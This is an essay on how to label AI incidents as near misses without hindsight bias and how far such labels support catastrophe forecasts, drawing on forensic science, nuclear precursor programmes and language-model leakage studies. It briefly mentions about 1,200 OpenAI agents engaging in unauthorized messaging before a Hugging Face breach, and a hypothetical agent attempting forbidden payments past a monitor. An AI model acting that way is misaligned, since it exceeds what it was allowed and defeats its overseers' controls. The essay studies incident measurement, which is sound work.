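In 2004, FBI examiners wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The US Justice Department's inspector general later concluded that Mayfield's prints had influenced how the examiners read the Madrid print. After seeing some real similarities, they began to find features in the Madrid print that weren't there.

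Forensic scientists have proposed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking to keep what examiners learn later from biasing how they read the evidence. The examiner first records the usable features of a crime scene print, and only then sees a suspect's print. The examiner may still change the first record, but has to mark and explain the change.

An incident coder can work in the same way, by writing down a judgment of the early evidence before reading about the outcome. Unlike permanent blinding, this lets the coder use the later facts eventually. It also keeps the coder from misremembering when their confidence grew. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which people repeatedly estimated the likelihood of an outcome as events unfolded, then learned the outcome and tried to reproduce their estimates. Participants remembered the pattern of their growing confidence well, but placed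 each increase earlier than it had happened.

A coder who has read everything about the Hugging Face breach will tend to say the danger became clear earlier than it did. A better method would be to ask the coder for one estimate from the documents up to 27 June, another after adding those up to 7 July, and a third after adding the rest.

Coding in stages takes time, and coders may stick to their first answer to look consistent. A project can check for this by giving some complete files to coders who never gave a first answer.

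### A protocol with two codes

The following procedure combines these methods. It is a proposal, and the evidence for it comes from studies of its parts.

1. **Fix the rules.** Before opening any file, the team defines serious harm, sets how probable it must have been for a near miss, and chooses the moment from which coders will judge.
2. **Choose the evidence cut-off date.** A general rule sets the date, such as the minute at which the failure began, so that nobody can pick a convenient one after reading the file.
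3. **Assemble only earlier documents.** Someone who will not code the incident collects the records from before the cut-off and adds a plain description of the failure.
4. **Remove outcome cues.** The same person deletes titles, summaries and phrases that give away the ending.
5. **Have two coders judge independently.** Each estimates the chance and size of the harm, says who could have recognized the danger, and chooses a label.
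6. **Reveal the later evidence.** Coders first learn new facts about the system, then how the incident ended, then what happened elsewhere.
7. **Code again.** The coders answer the same questions, still without consulting each other.
8. **Keep both codes.** The database stores the first and second answers with a reason for every change.

Assembling the file is the hardest part, because nearly every public document about an AI incident dates from after it. But later reports often reproduce earlier records. OpenAI's report of August 2026 describes alerts from June, and the person assembling the file could copy those dated facts and leave out the commentary. For incidents involving agents, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, which are the records a first file needs.

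Someone who assembles the case file knowing how the incident ended may still pick out the five worrying emails and overlook the rest. Using a fixed search rule, such as including every message about the system from the previous 30 days, prevents this. If there are thousands of messages, the person can take a random sample.

Some outcome cues are easy to find. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can detect bias in news, lists phrases such as "it was inevitable" and "they should have known" as signs of hindsight. A program could flag these for deletion, along with words such as "luckily" and "narrowly". *BAIT* also lists selective citation of early warnings, which is harder to catch because it depends on what the text omits. The length of a file can also be a cue, since disasters produce more paperwork than minor faults.

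Independent coding matters because a coder who sees a colleague's label will tend to accept it. *The Agent Incident Registry* rightly reports no agreement figures, because the second reviewer who checked all 487 records could see the existing labels.

Coders also need ordinary failures for comparison. A set of 60 files might contain, in random order, 20 suspected near misses, 20 routine failures of similar systems and 20 failures that ended in serious harm. Coders then can't assume that every file ends the same way. If blinded coders call the routine failures near misses as often as they do the suspected ones, the label isn't separating dangerous failures from harmless ones.

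After coders assign the first code, the project team can ask them to guess how each incident ended. Random guesses among the three groups would be right a third of the time. If coders are right much more often, the assembler should look for leftover cues to the ending, although good early evidence can also make an ending predictable.

### An invented incident

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to update its drug records. At 14:10 on 3 March 2025, the agent misreads a new label and records a blood thinner at a tenth of its true strength. The infusion pumps use this record, so they would give patients ten times the right dose. Under the project's rules, a failure is a near miss if, when it began, it had at least a 10% chance of causing serious harm.

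The first file ends at 14:10. It contains the agent's log, the manual for the pumps and a 20 February message in which the agent's developer told the pharmacy that it hadn't tested the new labels. According to the manual, the pumps' dose limits fail to block 1 in 50 overdoses of this size. Both coders assume that a nurse would miss half of those, and that any overdose the nurse missed would do serious harm. That makes the chance of harm $0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.01$, or 1%, and neither coder chooses "near miss".

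The coders then learn from a September investigation that a hospital engineer had switched off the dose limits on 12 January. That left only the nurse to catch the error, so they estimate the chance of harm at about 50%. Next they learn that a pharmacist looking for something else noticed the error at 16:00, before any patient received the drug. Finally they learn that the same error killed two patients at another hospital in July. One coder keeps the estimate at 50%, and the other raises it to 60% because nurses missed the error both times in July.

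The second coder also wants to write that the hospital should have known, and cites the July deaths. The rules don't allow this, because an answer about recognizability may change only if the coder can point to a record that existed before the cut-off. The engineer's log from January is such a record. Investigators found it in September, but the hospital had it all along, and the assembler would have included it in the first file if it had been available.

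| Question | First code | Second code | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely was serious harm? | 1% | 50% and 60% | The dose limits were off, and nurses missed the error in July |
| Was it a near miss? | No | Yes | The chance was above 10% |
| Could the hospital have recognized the danger? | Only as a remote one | Yes, but the information was scattered | The engineers had the January log, and the pharmacy had the developer's message |
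| Could the developer have recognized it? | Only as a remote one | No change | The developer could not see the engineer's log |

The reasons show that the dose limits account for nearly all of the change in the code. A reader with only the second code might suspect that the July deaths produced the label.

### Measuring the bias

To measure how much outcomes influence its coders, a project can randomly assign half of them to receive files that include the outcome and the other half to receive the same files without it. If 40% of informed coders and 25% of blinded coders choose "near miss", knowing the outcome adds 15 percentage points. Because the assignment is random, the groups should not differ systematically in anything else.

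The figure is uncertain if the groups are small. With 200 coders in each, the 95% confidence interval is

$$0.15 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{200} + \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{200}} \approx 0.15 \pm 0.09$$

or from 6 to 24 points. With 50 in each, the margin would be about 18 points, and the result would be compatible with no effect at all.

Few projects have 400 coders, but a smaller group can each judge several files. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* reports a study of this kind, in which 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners in the Netherlands each assessed decisions in six cases in 2023. Every case had two versions that differed only in the final sentence, which gave a good or bad outcome. Each supervisor saw three cases with good outcomes and three with bad ones. On a ten-point scale, the same decisions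 scored 6.26 on average after good outcomes and 5.25 after bad ones.

An incident project could give 20 coders 20 files each and include the ending in a random half of the files. That would produce 400 judgements, but they would be less informative than judgements from 400 people because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

The 15-point gap doesn't show which group is right. If 40% of the labels should be "near miss", the informed coders have the correct rate and the blinded coders are missing dangerous failures. If 25% should be, the blinded coders have the correct rate. If only 10% should be, both groups use the label too often, and knowing the outcome makes the error worse. Random assignment identifies what caused the gap between the two sets of labels, but neither set measures how dangerous the incidents were.

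Coders who know the outcome may be right to rate closeness and size differently from blinded coders, because an outcome can be evidence of how severe a fault was. But if both groups had the same early documents, a difference in their recognizability ratings is an error by the informed group. The blinded coders could still be wrong about what the documents meant.

Developers may sometimes be able to measure how close an AI agent's failure came to serious harm by rerunning it. A developer could restore the agent and its surroundings in a sealed copy, run the episode 1,000 times from the moment of failure and count how often serious harm follows. If it follows in 120 runs, the chance was about 12%, and the project can score both groups against that figure. This works only where the copy reproduces the safeguards, which would be hard if one of them was a person, such as a tired nurse.

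### Language models as coders

A language model can code thousands of files cheaply, as the pipeline behind the MIT AI Incident Tracker does. But the file or the model's training data can reveal an incident's outcome, and these two problems need different remedies.

Asking a model to disregard the outcome is unreliable if the outcome is in the file. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked two models to make decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared these answers with the models' "blind" answers, given when the prompt left out race and gender. For GPT-4.1, the average distance from the blind answer was 3.85 on a log-odds scale. It rose to 4.64 when they told the model to ignore race and gender, and to 9.24 when they asked what it would have decided without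 knowing them.

A fresh copy of the model that receives only the redacted text doesn't have to ignore the information that was removed. Christian and Mazor didn't test this with knowledge of outcomes, but it should also work when a file reveals how an incident ended. The project should assign the first code in a new session that contains only the early documents.

A fresh session can't remove what a model learned in training. Forecasting researchers have studied this problem because they often test models on questions whose answers are already known. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on more than 470 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Some had resolved before the models' training data ended and some afterwards. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. If this had worked, the models should have done about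 equally well on both sets, but the instruction closed 48% of the gap between them.

The models' explanations rarely revealed the leak. Almost 99% of the explanations from models trained to reason at length didn't mention later events, yet these models had a larger gap than the others. This limits tools such as the one in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), which checks the date of each claim in a model's explanation and makes the model try again if a claim is too recent. Such a check can detect a reference to a later death, but it misses cases where the model raised its estimate because of the death without mentioning it.

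Some of the 52% may not be leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, point out that models legitimately have more information about the period around the end of their training data, and that this information then becomes outdated. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after training, so no model could have memorized an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions.

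Li and colleagues partly answer this. Human forecasters found the study's two sets of questions about equally hard, and the accuracy of both models examined dropped sharply at each model's own cut-off. Zhang and Stadie also treat a sudden drop at the cut-off as a sign of leakage, since ordinary knowledge should fade gradually. But they tested for such drops and found no significant leakage in five models that a simple before-and-after comparison would have flagged. Incident projects should therefore test their own model instead of assuming that the 52% figure applies to it.

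Even a faint memory can matter. Zhang and Stadie model a leak as a pull that moves the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way from the honest answer to the true one. The squared error then shrinks by the fraction

$$1 - (1-w)^2 = w(2-w)$$

so a model that recalls half of the signal gets 75% of the benefit of full memorization. For example, an honest forecast of 20% for something that happened has a squared error of 0.64. Moving halfway to certainty makes the forecast 60% and cuts the error to 0.16. On this model, leakage is worst for outcomes that were surprising and widely reported. That describes famous AI accidents well, so a model may be nearly blind on routine failures but badly biased on the cases that people care about most.

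A date alone can prompt a model to use later knowledge. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave 15 models monthly snapshots of the US economy and asked for market predictions. With all six models from 2026, adding the date made predictions for crisis months gloomier relative to those for calm years. When Jia put false dates on the snapshots, how gloomy the predictions were tended to depend on the false date. Whoever assembles the incident descriptions should therefore remove company names and replace calendar dates with labels such as "day 1" and "day 12". Jia notes that masking removes the trigger but leaves the knowledge in the model. A model might still recognize an incident in which a self-driving car ran a red light in San Francisco.

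Using a model that predates the outcome is safer. The developer's stated cut-off isn't a reliable guide, since Jia found models whose usable knowledge ended as much as eight months before it, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can also extend a few months past it. The same paper recommends using the release date as a strict limit, as long as the developer hasn't updated the model since. For example, a model released in May 2026 can't have information about the July breach of Hugging Face if its internet access is switched off. Projects should keep copies of older open-weight models for this purpose.

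No capable model has a training cut-off early enough to code an incident from 2016 without later knowledge, but researchers have begun to train models only on text from before a set date. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve, with annual cut-offs from 2013 to 2024, and *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes others that can follow instructions in a chat. The *DatedGPT* model for 2016 should contain no information about Uber's fatal crash in 2018. However, it has only 1.3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so it is probably too weak to judge a complicated file.

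Keeping later text out of the training data is also difficult. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

Projects often check a model's codes by having another model repeat the coding. *Whose Risks Count?* used Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, which agreed closely on the type of risk (kappa 0.88 to 0.90). This agreement shows that the codebook gives repeatable answers, but it is weak evidence that the answers are correct, because both models come from Anthropic and may have learned the same things about the same incidents.

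Shared errors raise agreement between two models without making either more accurate. Suppose two models each give the wrong yes-or-no label to 20 of 100 files. If their errors are independent, they will agree on about 68 files (64 where both are right and 4 where both are wrong). If they make the same 20 errors, they will agree on all 100.

The researchers also compared Opus with a human coder on 100 incidents and found a kappa of 0.92, which is better evidence for the labels they needed. For near misses, though, a human coder who has also read how the incident ended could have the same hindsight bias as the model. Agreement with people who don't know the outcome, or with another developer's model that predates it, would be stronger evidence.

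### The facts that blinding leaves out

An engineer could object that the most useful facts about a hazard often emerge late, as they did with Uber's mapping fault. In the hypothetical hospital, the first code put the danger at 1% when it was actually 50%. A database with only blinded codes would be fair to the people involved but would mislead the next hospital to install the same agent.

The objection holds for blinded codes used alone, so the protocol adds a second code. Coders first record a judgement of the early facts, then see the later facts and code the incident again, without discarding any information. The second code is the better guide to closeness and size, while the first remains the starting point for recognizability.

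Having two codes lets people quote whichever suits them. The hospital could cite the 1% figure and a critic could cite the 50% figure, both from the same database. Publishing the question and the cut-off date beside each figure would make selective quoting easier to detect.

The time required is a more serious problem. If assembling a file takes three hours and each of the four codes takes half an hour, one incident takes five hours. At that rate, 1,200 incidents would take 6,000 hours, or more than three years of full-time work for one person. A project with less money could apply the full protocol to a random sample of 100 incidents, which would take about 500 hours, and use the results to estimate how far hindsight has shifted the labels on the rest. The sample has to be random because coders, human or AI, are most likely to recognize famous incidents.

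## What coding errors do to forecasts

Forecasters would use near-miss labels to estimate how often AI failures will end in catastrophe. But true near misses are rare among recorded incidents, so wrongly labeling even a small share of the other incidents as near misses can triple a forecast. If coders become more alarmed from one year to the next, the change in their coding alone will make AI seem to have become more dangerous.

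### Adding up the probabilities

The standard method comes from nuclear safety. Analysts look for precursors, which are events that complete part of a sequence leading to a serious accident. For each precursor they estimate the conditional probability of catastrophe, usually from how likely the remaining barriers were to fail. The expected number of catastrophes is the sum of these probabilities:

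$$E = p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n$$

Suppose a company's AI agents have three precursors in a year, with 10%, 1% and 1% chances of leading to a catastrophe. These add up to 0.12, so the company should expect about one catastrophe in eight such years.

A forecast for next year also depends on exposure, the amount of AI use in which something could go wrong:

$$\text{forecast} = E \times \frac{\text{next year's exposure}}{\text{this year's exposure}}$$

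If the agents worked 10 million hours this year and will work 30 million next year, the forecast rises to 0.36. This assumes that each hour of work stays as dangerous as before, which is doubtful when developers replace their models every few months.

### The first nuclear estimate

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, a few months after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In 1978, a review committee had recommended that the NRC make more use of operating records when estimating risk.

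The first results came from Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. They screened about 19,400 reports of events at US nuclear power stations from 1969 to 1979, examined 529 closely and classed 169 as precursors. For each precursor, they drew an event tree and used it to calculate the chance that the event would end in severe core damage. An event tree is a diagram that branches at every safety system according to whether it works or fails. The chance was about 1 in 1,000 or more for 52 precursors.

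Three Mile Island received a probability of 1 because the damage had happened. A 1975 cable fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama received 0.39, and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California received 0.25. The probabilities of all 52 events add up to about 1.94. US reactors had run for a combined 432 years in that period, so the estimated frequency was

$$\frac{1.94}{432} \approx 0.0045$$

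or one accident in roughly 220 years of running a reactor. That is the top of the range that Minarick and Kukielka gave, and the bottom was 0.0017, or one in about 590 years.

Three of the 52 events, including Browns Ferry, make up about 85% of the sum. Mistakes about the other 49 hardly affect the forecast, but a mistake about Browns Ferry changes it a great deal.

The NRC still runs the programme. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) defines a precursor as an event with at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of core damage, with a higher threshold for some routine shutdowns. A "significant precursor" has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance, and the NRC reports these to Congress every year. Initial screening removes about 85% of the reports that power stations file.

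NRC analysts also limit which further failures they imagine. *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, explains that if analysts combined every event with a rupture of the reactor vessel, which would make it impossible to cool the core, every event would be a precursor. People who code AI incidents need a similar limit.

### What the industry disputed

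The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, reviewed the 1982 study and concluded that its estimate was thirty times too high. Minogue (1983) summarizes the objections in *Interim Research Information Letter 136 for the Accident Sequence Precursor Program*. INPO thought that the event trees did not match the equipment at real power stations, that some of the failures were not relevant, and that the study underestimated operators' ability to improvise in an emergency.

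Some of INPO's choices lowered its estimate. It counted years of reactor operation into 1982 but added no precursors from after 1979, which increased exposure without increasing the sum of the probabilities. It also reduced the estimate to account for the expected effect of repairs made after the accidents.

Science Applications, which had done much of the original study, commissioned its own review. *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983) lists the original probabilities beside INPO's. Both teams used comparable event trees for the Browns Ferry fire, but INPO put the chance of core damage below 0.0036, less than a hundredth of the original 0.39. The original probabilities, excluding Three Mile Island, add up to about 0.94, while INPO's upper limits for the events it reassessed add up to about 0.03.

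Basin and colleagues attribute much of the gap to systematic bias in each team's judgements, even though the teams were engineers with detailed knowledge of pumps and valves. People who estimate the same kind of probability for an AI agent from two news articles could easily disagree by more.

The NRC's contractors lowered their range only slightly, to between 0.0013 and 0.0035. Minogue called this frequency the least reliable of the programme's results, because estimates depend more on extrapolation and less on observation the further they go along an event tree.

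INPO also objected to adding an actual accident to the probabilities of events that had ended safely. This is a form of double counting that depends on knowing the outcome. Suppose 100 precursors each have a 1% chance of catastrophe, so the correct sum is 1, and one of them does end in catastrophe. If the analyst counts that one as 1 and the other 99 as 0.01 each, the sum is 1.99, nearly twice the correct figure.

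One remedy is to give every precursor the probability of catastrophe it had before anyone knew the outcome. Basin and colleagues describe a version of this for Three Mile Island, in which the analyst treats only the early part of the accident as the precursor and assigns probabilities to what followed. The catastrophe may still show that these probabilities are too low, in which case the analyst should revise them for all similar events instead of setting one of them to 1.

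Double counting can also happen when a catastrophe needs both a trigger and a broken safeguard. Suppose an AI agent tries to make a forbidden payment twice a year, and the monitor that should block it is out of order 1% of the time. The expected number of forbidden payments that go through is $2 \times 0.01 = 0.02$ a year. An analyst can get this figure by adding up the chance that the monitor was out of order at each attempt, or by adding up the chance of an attempt during each of the monitor's breakdowns. Adding the two results together counts every possible accident twice and gives 0.04.

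The original nuclear study included precursors of both kinds. Statisticians including Vicki Bier and Lee Abramson later proposed ways to avoid the overlap. Johnson and Rasmuson (1996), in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*, developed a Bayesian method for estimating yearly frequencies from precursors. When an event includes both a trigger and a broken safeguard, the NRC now calculates a figure for each and uses the higher.

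No commercial reactor in the United States has suffered severe core damage since Three Mile Island, in more than 4,000 reactor-years of operation. Even the lowest rate in the 1982 estimate's range, 0.0017 per reactor-year, would imply about seven accidents in that time, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.1%. The programme's estimate for 1980 and 1981 was much lower, at 0.00016 (Sattison, 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*). That rate would mean about 0.6 accidents over the same period, so the absence of any is unsurprising.

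This doesn't prove that INPO was right. Power stations changed their equipment and training after Three Mile Island, and Basin and colleagues had warned that the estimate was "not predictive" for that reason. A forecast that frightens people into making repairs can look wrong afterwards even if it was right at the time. The same will be true of AI, where a company may fix a fault within days of reading about it.

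### Sixty-five labels for twenty near misses

AI incident databases have no event trees. At best, a coder labels each incident as a near miss or not, so a forecaster has to give every near miss the same probability of catastrophe.

Suppose that a database holds 1,000 incidents, of which 20 are true near misses, each with a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe. The correct sum is 0.20. The coders are fairly good, catching 80% of the near misses and wrongly labelling only 5% of the other incidents. They produce

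$$0.80 \times 20 + 0.05 \times 980 = 16 + 49 = 65$$

labels. A forecaster who gives each label a 1% probability will predict 0.65 catastrophes, more than three times the correct figure. Only a quarter of the labels are right. The coders are four times as likely to miss a true near miss as to mislabel another incident, but the other incidents are 49 times as numerous, so false labels dominate the total.

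If the same coders had wrongly labelled only 2% of the other incidents as near misses a year earlier, they would have produced about 36 labels. The count would then have risen from 36 to 65, and the forecast from 0.36 to 0.65, even though AI had become no more dangerous. Hindsight bias could produce this pattern if a fatal accident between the two years led coders to see ordinary failures as warnings.

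Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a rare disease. Their usual correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, works here too. If $N$ is the number of incidents, $s$ the share of true near misses that coders catch and $f$ the share of other incidents that they wrongly label, then

$$\text{true near misses} = \frac{\text{labels} - fN}{s - f} = \frac{65 - 50}{0.80 - 0.05} = 20$$

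The correction works only if the forecaster knows the false-label rate very precisely. A forecaster who assumes a rate of 4% will estimate 33 near misses, while one who assumes 6% will estimate 7. Measuring a 5% rate to within one percentage point would take about 1,800 files with known correct labels, more than the database contains. A random sample of 100 files, which is as many as a small project could put through the full two-code protocol, would leave a margin of error of about four percentage points.

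Rechecking only the 65 labels would take less time, 325 hours at five hours a file. A team that judged well would remove the 49 false labels, but the four missed near misses would remain among the 935 unlabelled files. A random sample of 100 of those files would usually contain none of the four. However, missing them lowers the forecast only from 0.20 to 0.16.

False labels would not distort a forecast if its probability of catastrophe per label came from past labels of the same kind. If long experience showed one catastrophe for every 325 labelled events, including the falsely labelled ones, a forecaster with 65 labels would correctly expect 0.20 catastrophes. The engineers in Sandman's chemical tank example have that experience, but AI forecasters don't. Even with it, the ratio would no longer hold if the share of false labels changed.

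Giving every near miss the same probability can also hide the event that adds most to the risk. Suppose that 19 of the 20 near misses had a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and the last had an 18.1% chance. The probabilities still sum to 0.20, but the sum falls to 0.019 if the coders overlook the last event. Since three events dominated the nuclear estimate, AI forecasters should expect a few to dominate theirs and spend most of their time on the worst cases.

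Hindsight can distort the probabilities as well as the labels. Knowing that nobody was hurt might lead an analyst to lower each probability from 1% to 0.5%, in which case 65 labels would give a forecast of 0.33. That is closer to the truth than 0.65, but only because the two errors happen to have opposite effects. After a year with a serious accident, both could raise the forecast.

### Why the count might rise

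False labels are only one possible reason for a rise in the count from 36 to 65. The table shows four, each large enough to explain the whole rise. In the last three, the false-label rate stays at 2%.

| What changed | Recorded incidents | True near misses among them | Correct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coders' false-label rate rises from 2% to 5% | 1,000 | 20 | No change |
| Journalists report a larger share of incidents | About 1,830 | 37 | No change |
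| People use AI more | About 1,830 | 37 | Up by about 80% |
| Each use of AI becomes more dangerous | 1,000 | 58 | Nearly triples |

Better reporting and wider use look identical in the database, so a forecaster needs outside information to tell them apart. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* sets out a method for this. The analyst first writes a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period, then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and compares how fast each has grown.

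The paper applies this to Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. It estimates that chatbots encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, a rise of about 70%. But the number of conversations on the subject tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with such a response fell from 60% to about 33%.

The direction is plausible, but the figures depend heavily on assumptions. Most of them extend OpenAI's published ChatGPT data to every other chatbot. After allowing for rough uncertainties, the method gave a 59% probability that use was growing while each use became safer, 10% that each use was becoming more dangerous, and 32% that the data were inconclusive.

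*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* could not classify the trend in cyberattacks or deepfake scams. Attackers don't disclose how often they try, and failed attempts mostly go unreported. This is a problem for near-miss forecasting because failed attacks are often the events a forecaster wants to count.

Comparing two periods cancels out a constant bias. If newspapers cover one incident in ten in both years, the trend is still correct. But hindsight bias is unlikely to stay constant, since it should grow after a disaster and perhaps fade in quiet years. Relabelling last year's 1,000 files would reveal such a change, because the count would rise from 36 to 65 even though the files were the same.

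Reporting also varies widely between fields. Sattison describes reporting compliance among nuclear power stations as "virtually absolute", because the NRC keeps inspectors at each one and the penalties for not reporting are severe. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that US aviation systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. With that figure, an analyst with 910 reports can infer that about 1,000 collisions occurred.

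At the Dutch chemical plant, by contrast, operators said they would normally have reported only 3 of the 33 mistakes they had corrected. An analyst would have to multiply such reports by eleven, and a small error in the reporting rate would change the estimated total a lot. There is no comparable estimate of what share of AI near misses reach a database, so analysts don't know whether to multiply by two or by a thousand.

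### Duplicates and changing definitions

A forecaster first has to make sure that each event appears only once. The chatbot study searched the OECD's monitor for self-harm cases and found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Most were duplicates or articles about a general problem rather than a particular event. Removing them left one case in 2024 and three in 2025, which reduced the apparent rise from tenfold to threefold. Exposure also grew about threefold, and with so few cases even the smaller rise could be due to chance.

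The AI Incident Database had a different problem in the same study. Its matching entries rose only from 2 to 12, but the estimated number of harmful conversations in them rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of those conversations came from two entries about chatbots in general, one of them about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. A forecaster who counted harms would get a much steeper trend than one who counted entries.

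It is often unclear what counts as a duplicate. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. About 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the unauthorized messaging that came before the breach of Hugging Face, and a database could reasonably record this as one event or several.

For the expected number of catastrophes, the analyst can count every occurrence that had its own chance of ending badly, even if they share a cause. Fifty cars with a 1% chance each give an expected 0.5 catastrophes either way. But the chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how closely the cars are linked. If they are independent, it is

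$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

If one hidden condition determines whether all fifty crash together, the chance of at least one crash is 1%, but all fifty would crash in that case. A forecast should therefore give both the expected number of crashes and the chance of at least one, since they can lead to very different precautions.

Changing definitions can create a false trend. In its analysis of 1987, the nuclear programme identified 63 precursors but began limiting the main part of its report to those with at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of core damage. Of the 63, 33 met that threshold, and the programme reported 32 for 1988, so there was almost no change. Comparing 63 with 32 would wrongly suggest that risk had halved. Sattison warns against reading overall risk trends from the programme's reports, because its selection rules and models kept changing.

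AI categories will probably change faster. Sidhu and colleagues point out that coders using a list of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Updating the list makes it useful again but breaks comparison with earlier years. Database maintainers can avoid this by keeping the old codes beside the new ones and applying both sets of rules to the same sample of incidents whenever the rules change.

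### What the missing catastrophes show

Forecasters could correct their probabilities against experience if there were enough accidents, but they learn slowly when all they have are near misses that ended harmlessly. For example, 30 nuclear close calls without a war would barely help them tell a 1% risk of war per close call from a 0.1% risk.

About 330 AI near misses without a catastrophe would favour a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per near miss over a 1% chance by 20 to 1. At 20 near misses a year, reaching that number would take more than 16 years. False labels can make the evidence look stronger than it is. A database that collects 65 labels a year will pass 330 in just over five years, but if only a quarter of them are true near misses, the evidence favours the lower figure by about 2 to 1.

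Incidents wrongly coded as near misses can cause opposite errors in forecasts. A forecaster who has already settled on the probability that a near miss leads to catastrophe will predict too many catastrophes, while one who estimates that probability from a record in which these incidents caused no harm will conclude that near misses are safer than they are.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record understates the risk of human extinction, because people can never find their own extinction in their past, however likely it was.

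If 100 inhabited planets each had a 50% chance of a giant asteroid impact that only one population in ten survives, about 50 populations would avoid an impact and 5 would survive one. Only 9% of these 55 populations would find an impact in their history, although half of the planets had been hit. If they took 9% as the risk, they would greatly underestimate it.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that this does not create a bias. Adding another 100 planets, each with only a 1% chance of an impact, illustrates his reasoning. About 99 of these have a clean history, compared with 50 of the dangerous planets. A population with a clean history is therefore about twice as likely to live on a safe planet as on a dangerous one, which is the result ordinary statistics gives without any correction.

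A defender of the anthropic shadow can answer that only survivors can ask the question, so they should compare themselves only with other survivors. Almost all survivors on safe planets have a clean history, but so do 91% of survivors on dangerous planets, which makes a clean history almost useless as evidence of safety. The disagreement is about whether a population's own survival counts as evidence. John Leslie's firing squad example suggests that it does. A prisoner whom fifty marksmen have all missed could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose.

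The dispute over the anthropic shadow hardly affects most AI forecasts. If an AI failure caused a blackout that killed thousands of people, plenty of others would be left to record it, so the absence of such a blackout from the databases is ordinary evidence that they are rare. The shadow could matter only for disasters that leave almost nobody alive. Even then, survivors can count the near misses if someone noticed them.

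### Forecasts that the records can support

Minogue thought that the nuclear programme was most reliable for identifying which kinds of event were most likely to lead to core damage. The 52 leading precursors were still a "reasonably defensible" list of the most important events, although nobody agreed on their probabilities. Basin and colleagues also accepted the method for ranking events, but warned that another team's ranking could be equally valid. AI records can probably support a similar ranking now. An analyst can say that a hospital agent whose last safeguard was a tired nurse deserves attention before a chatbot that gave bad tax advice, without knowing the probability of serious harm in either case.

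The records can also support forecasts about the databases themselves, such as how many incidents involving children the AI Incident Database will add next year. These forecasts can help editors plan their work, but they are a poor measure of danger, because the number depends on what journalists report and what editors add as well as on AI.

Harm per use can be forecast where someone measures both harm and use. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* names vehicle crash filings as a source reliable enough to use directly, and self-driving car companies also know how far their cars travel. The paper's chatbot estimates are weaker but still indicate the direction of the trend. However, the paper compares only past periods and doesn't predict any future year. Sidhu and colleagues say that forecasting from AI incident data has barely begun.

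A yearly probability of AI catastrophe is beyond what the near-miss records can support. In the example with 65 labels, an error of one percentage point in the false-label rate gave anything from 7 to 33 true near misses. If the chance of catastrophe per near miss could be anywhere from 0.01% to 3%, the forecast could be anywhere from

$$7 \times 0.0001 = 0.0007 \quad \text{to} \quad 33 \times 0.03 \approx 1$$

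catastrophes a year. The monitoring paper advises analysts to give no estimate when the plausible range covers more than a factor of 100, and this one covers more than 1,000. Forecasters can still estimate the risk from other evidence, such as what AI models can do and how well developers contain them, but they shouldn't present the result as a finding from incident data.

### Testing a forecast with frozen records

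Anyone can fit a forecast to a past they already know, so a fair test has to fix everything in advance. A team starting on 1 January 2027 would save a copy of the database, its near-miss labels, the coding rules and the exposure figures. If a language model did the coding, the team would also save the exact version of the model. The team would then write down the question, the forecast and the rule for deciding what happened, and publish all of this before the year's events occur.

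Saving a copy of the database matters because editors add old incidents years later, merge duplicates and correct dates. If a team downloads the database in 2028 and selects incidents from before 2027, it will get some that nobody had recorded by then, including failures that became interesting only because of a later accident. The AI Incident Database publishes dated copies of its contents, so researchers can also run this test on past years. The OECD's monitor offers no bulk download, only up to 100 search results at a time, so a team would have to save the results itself as it went along.

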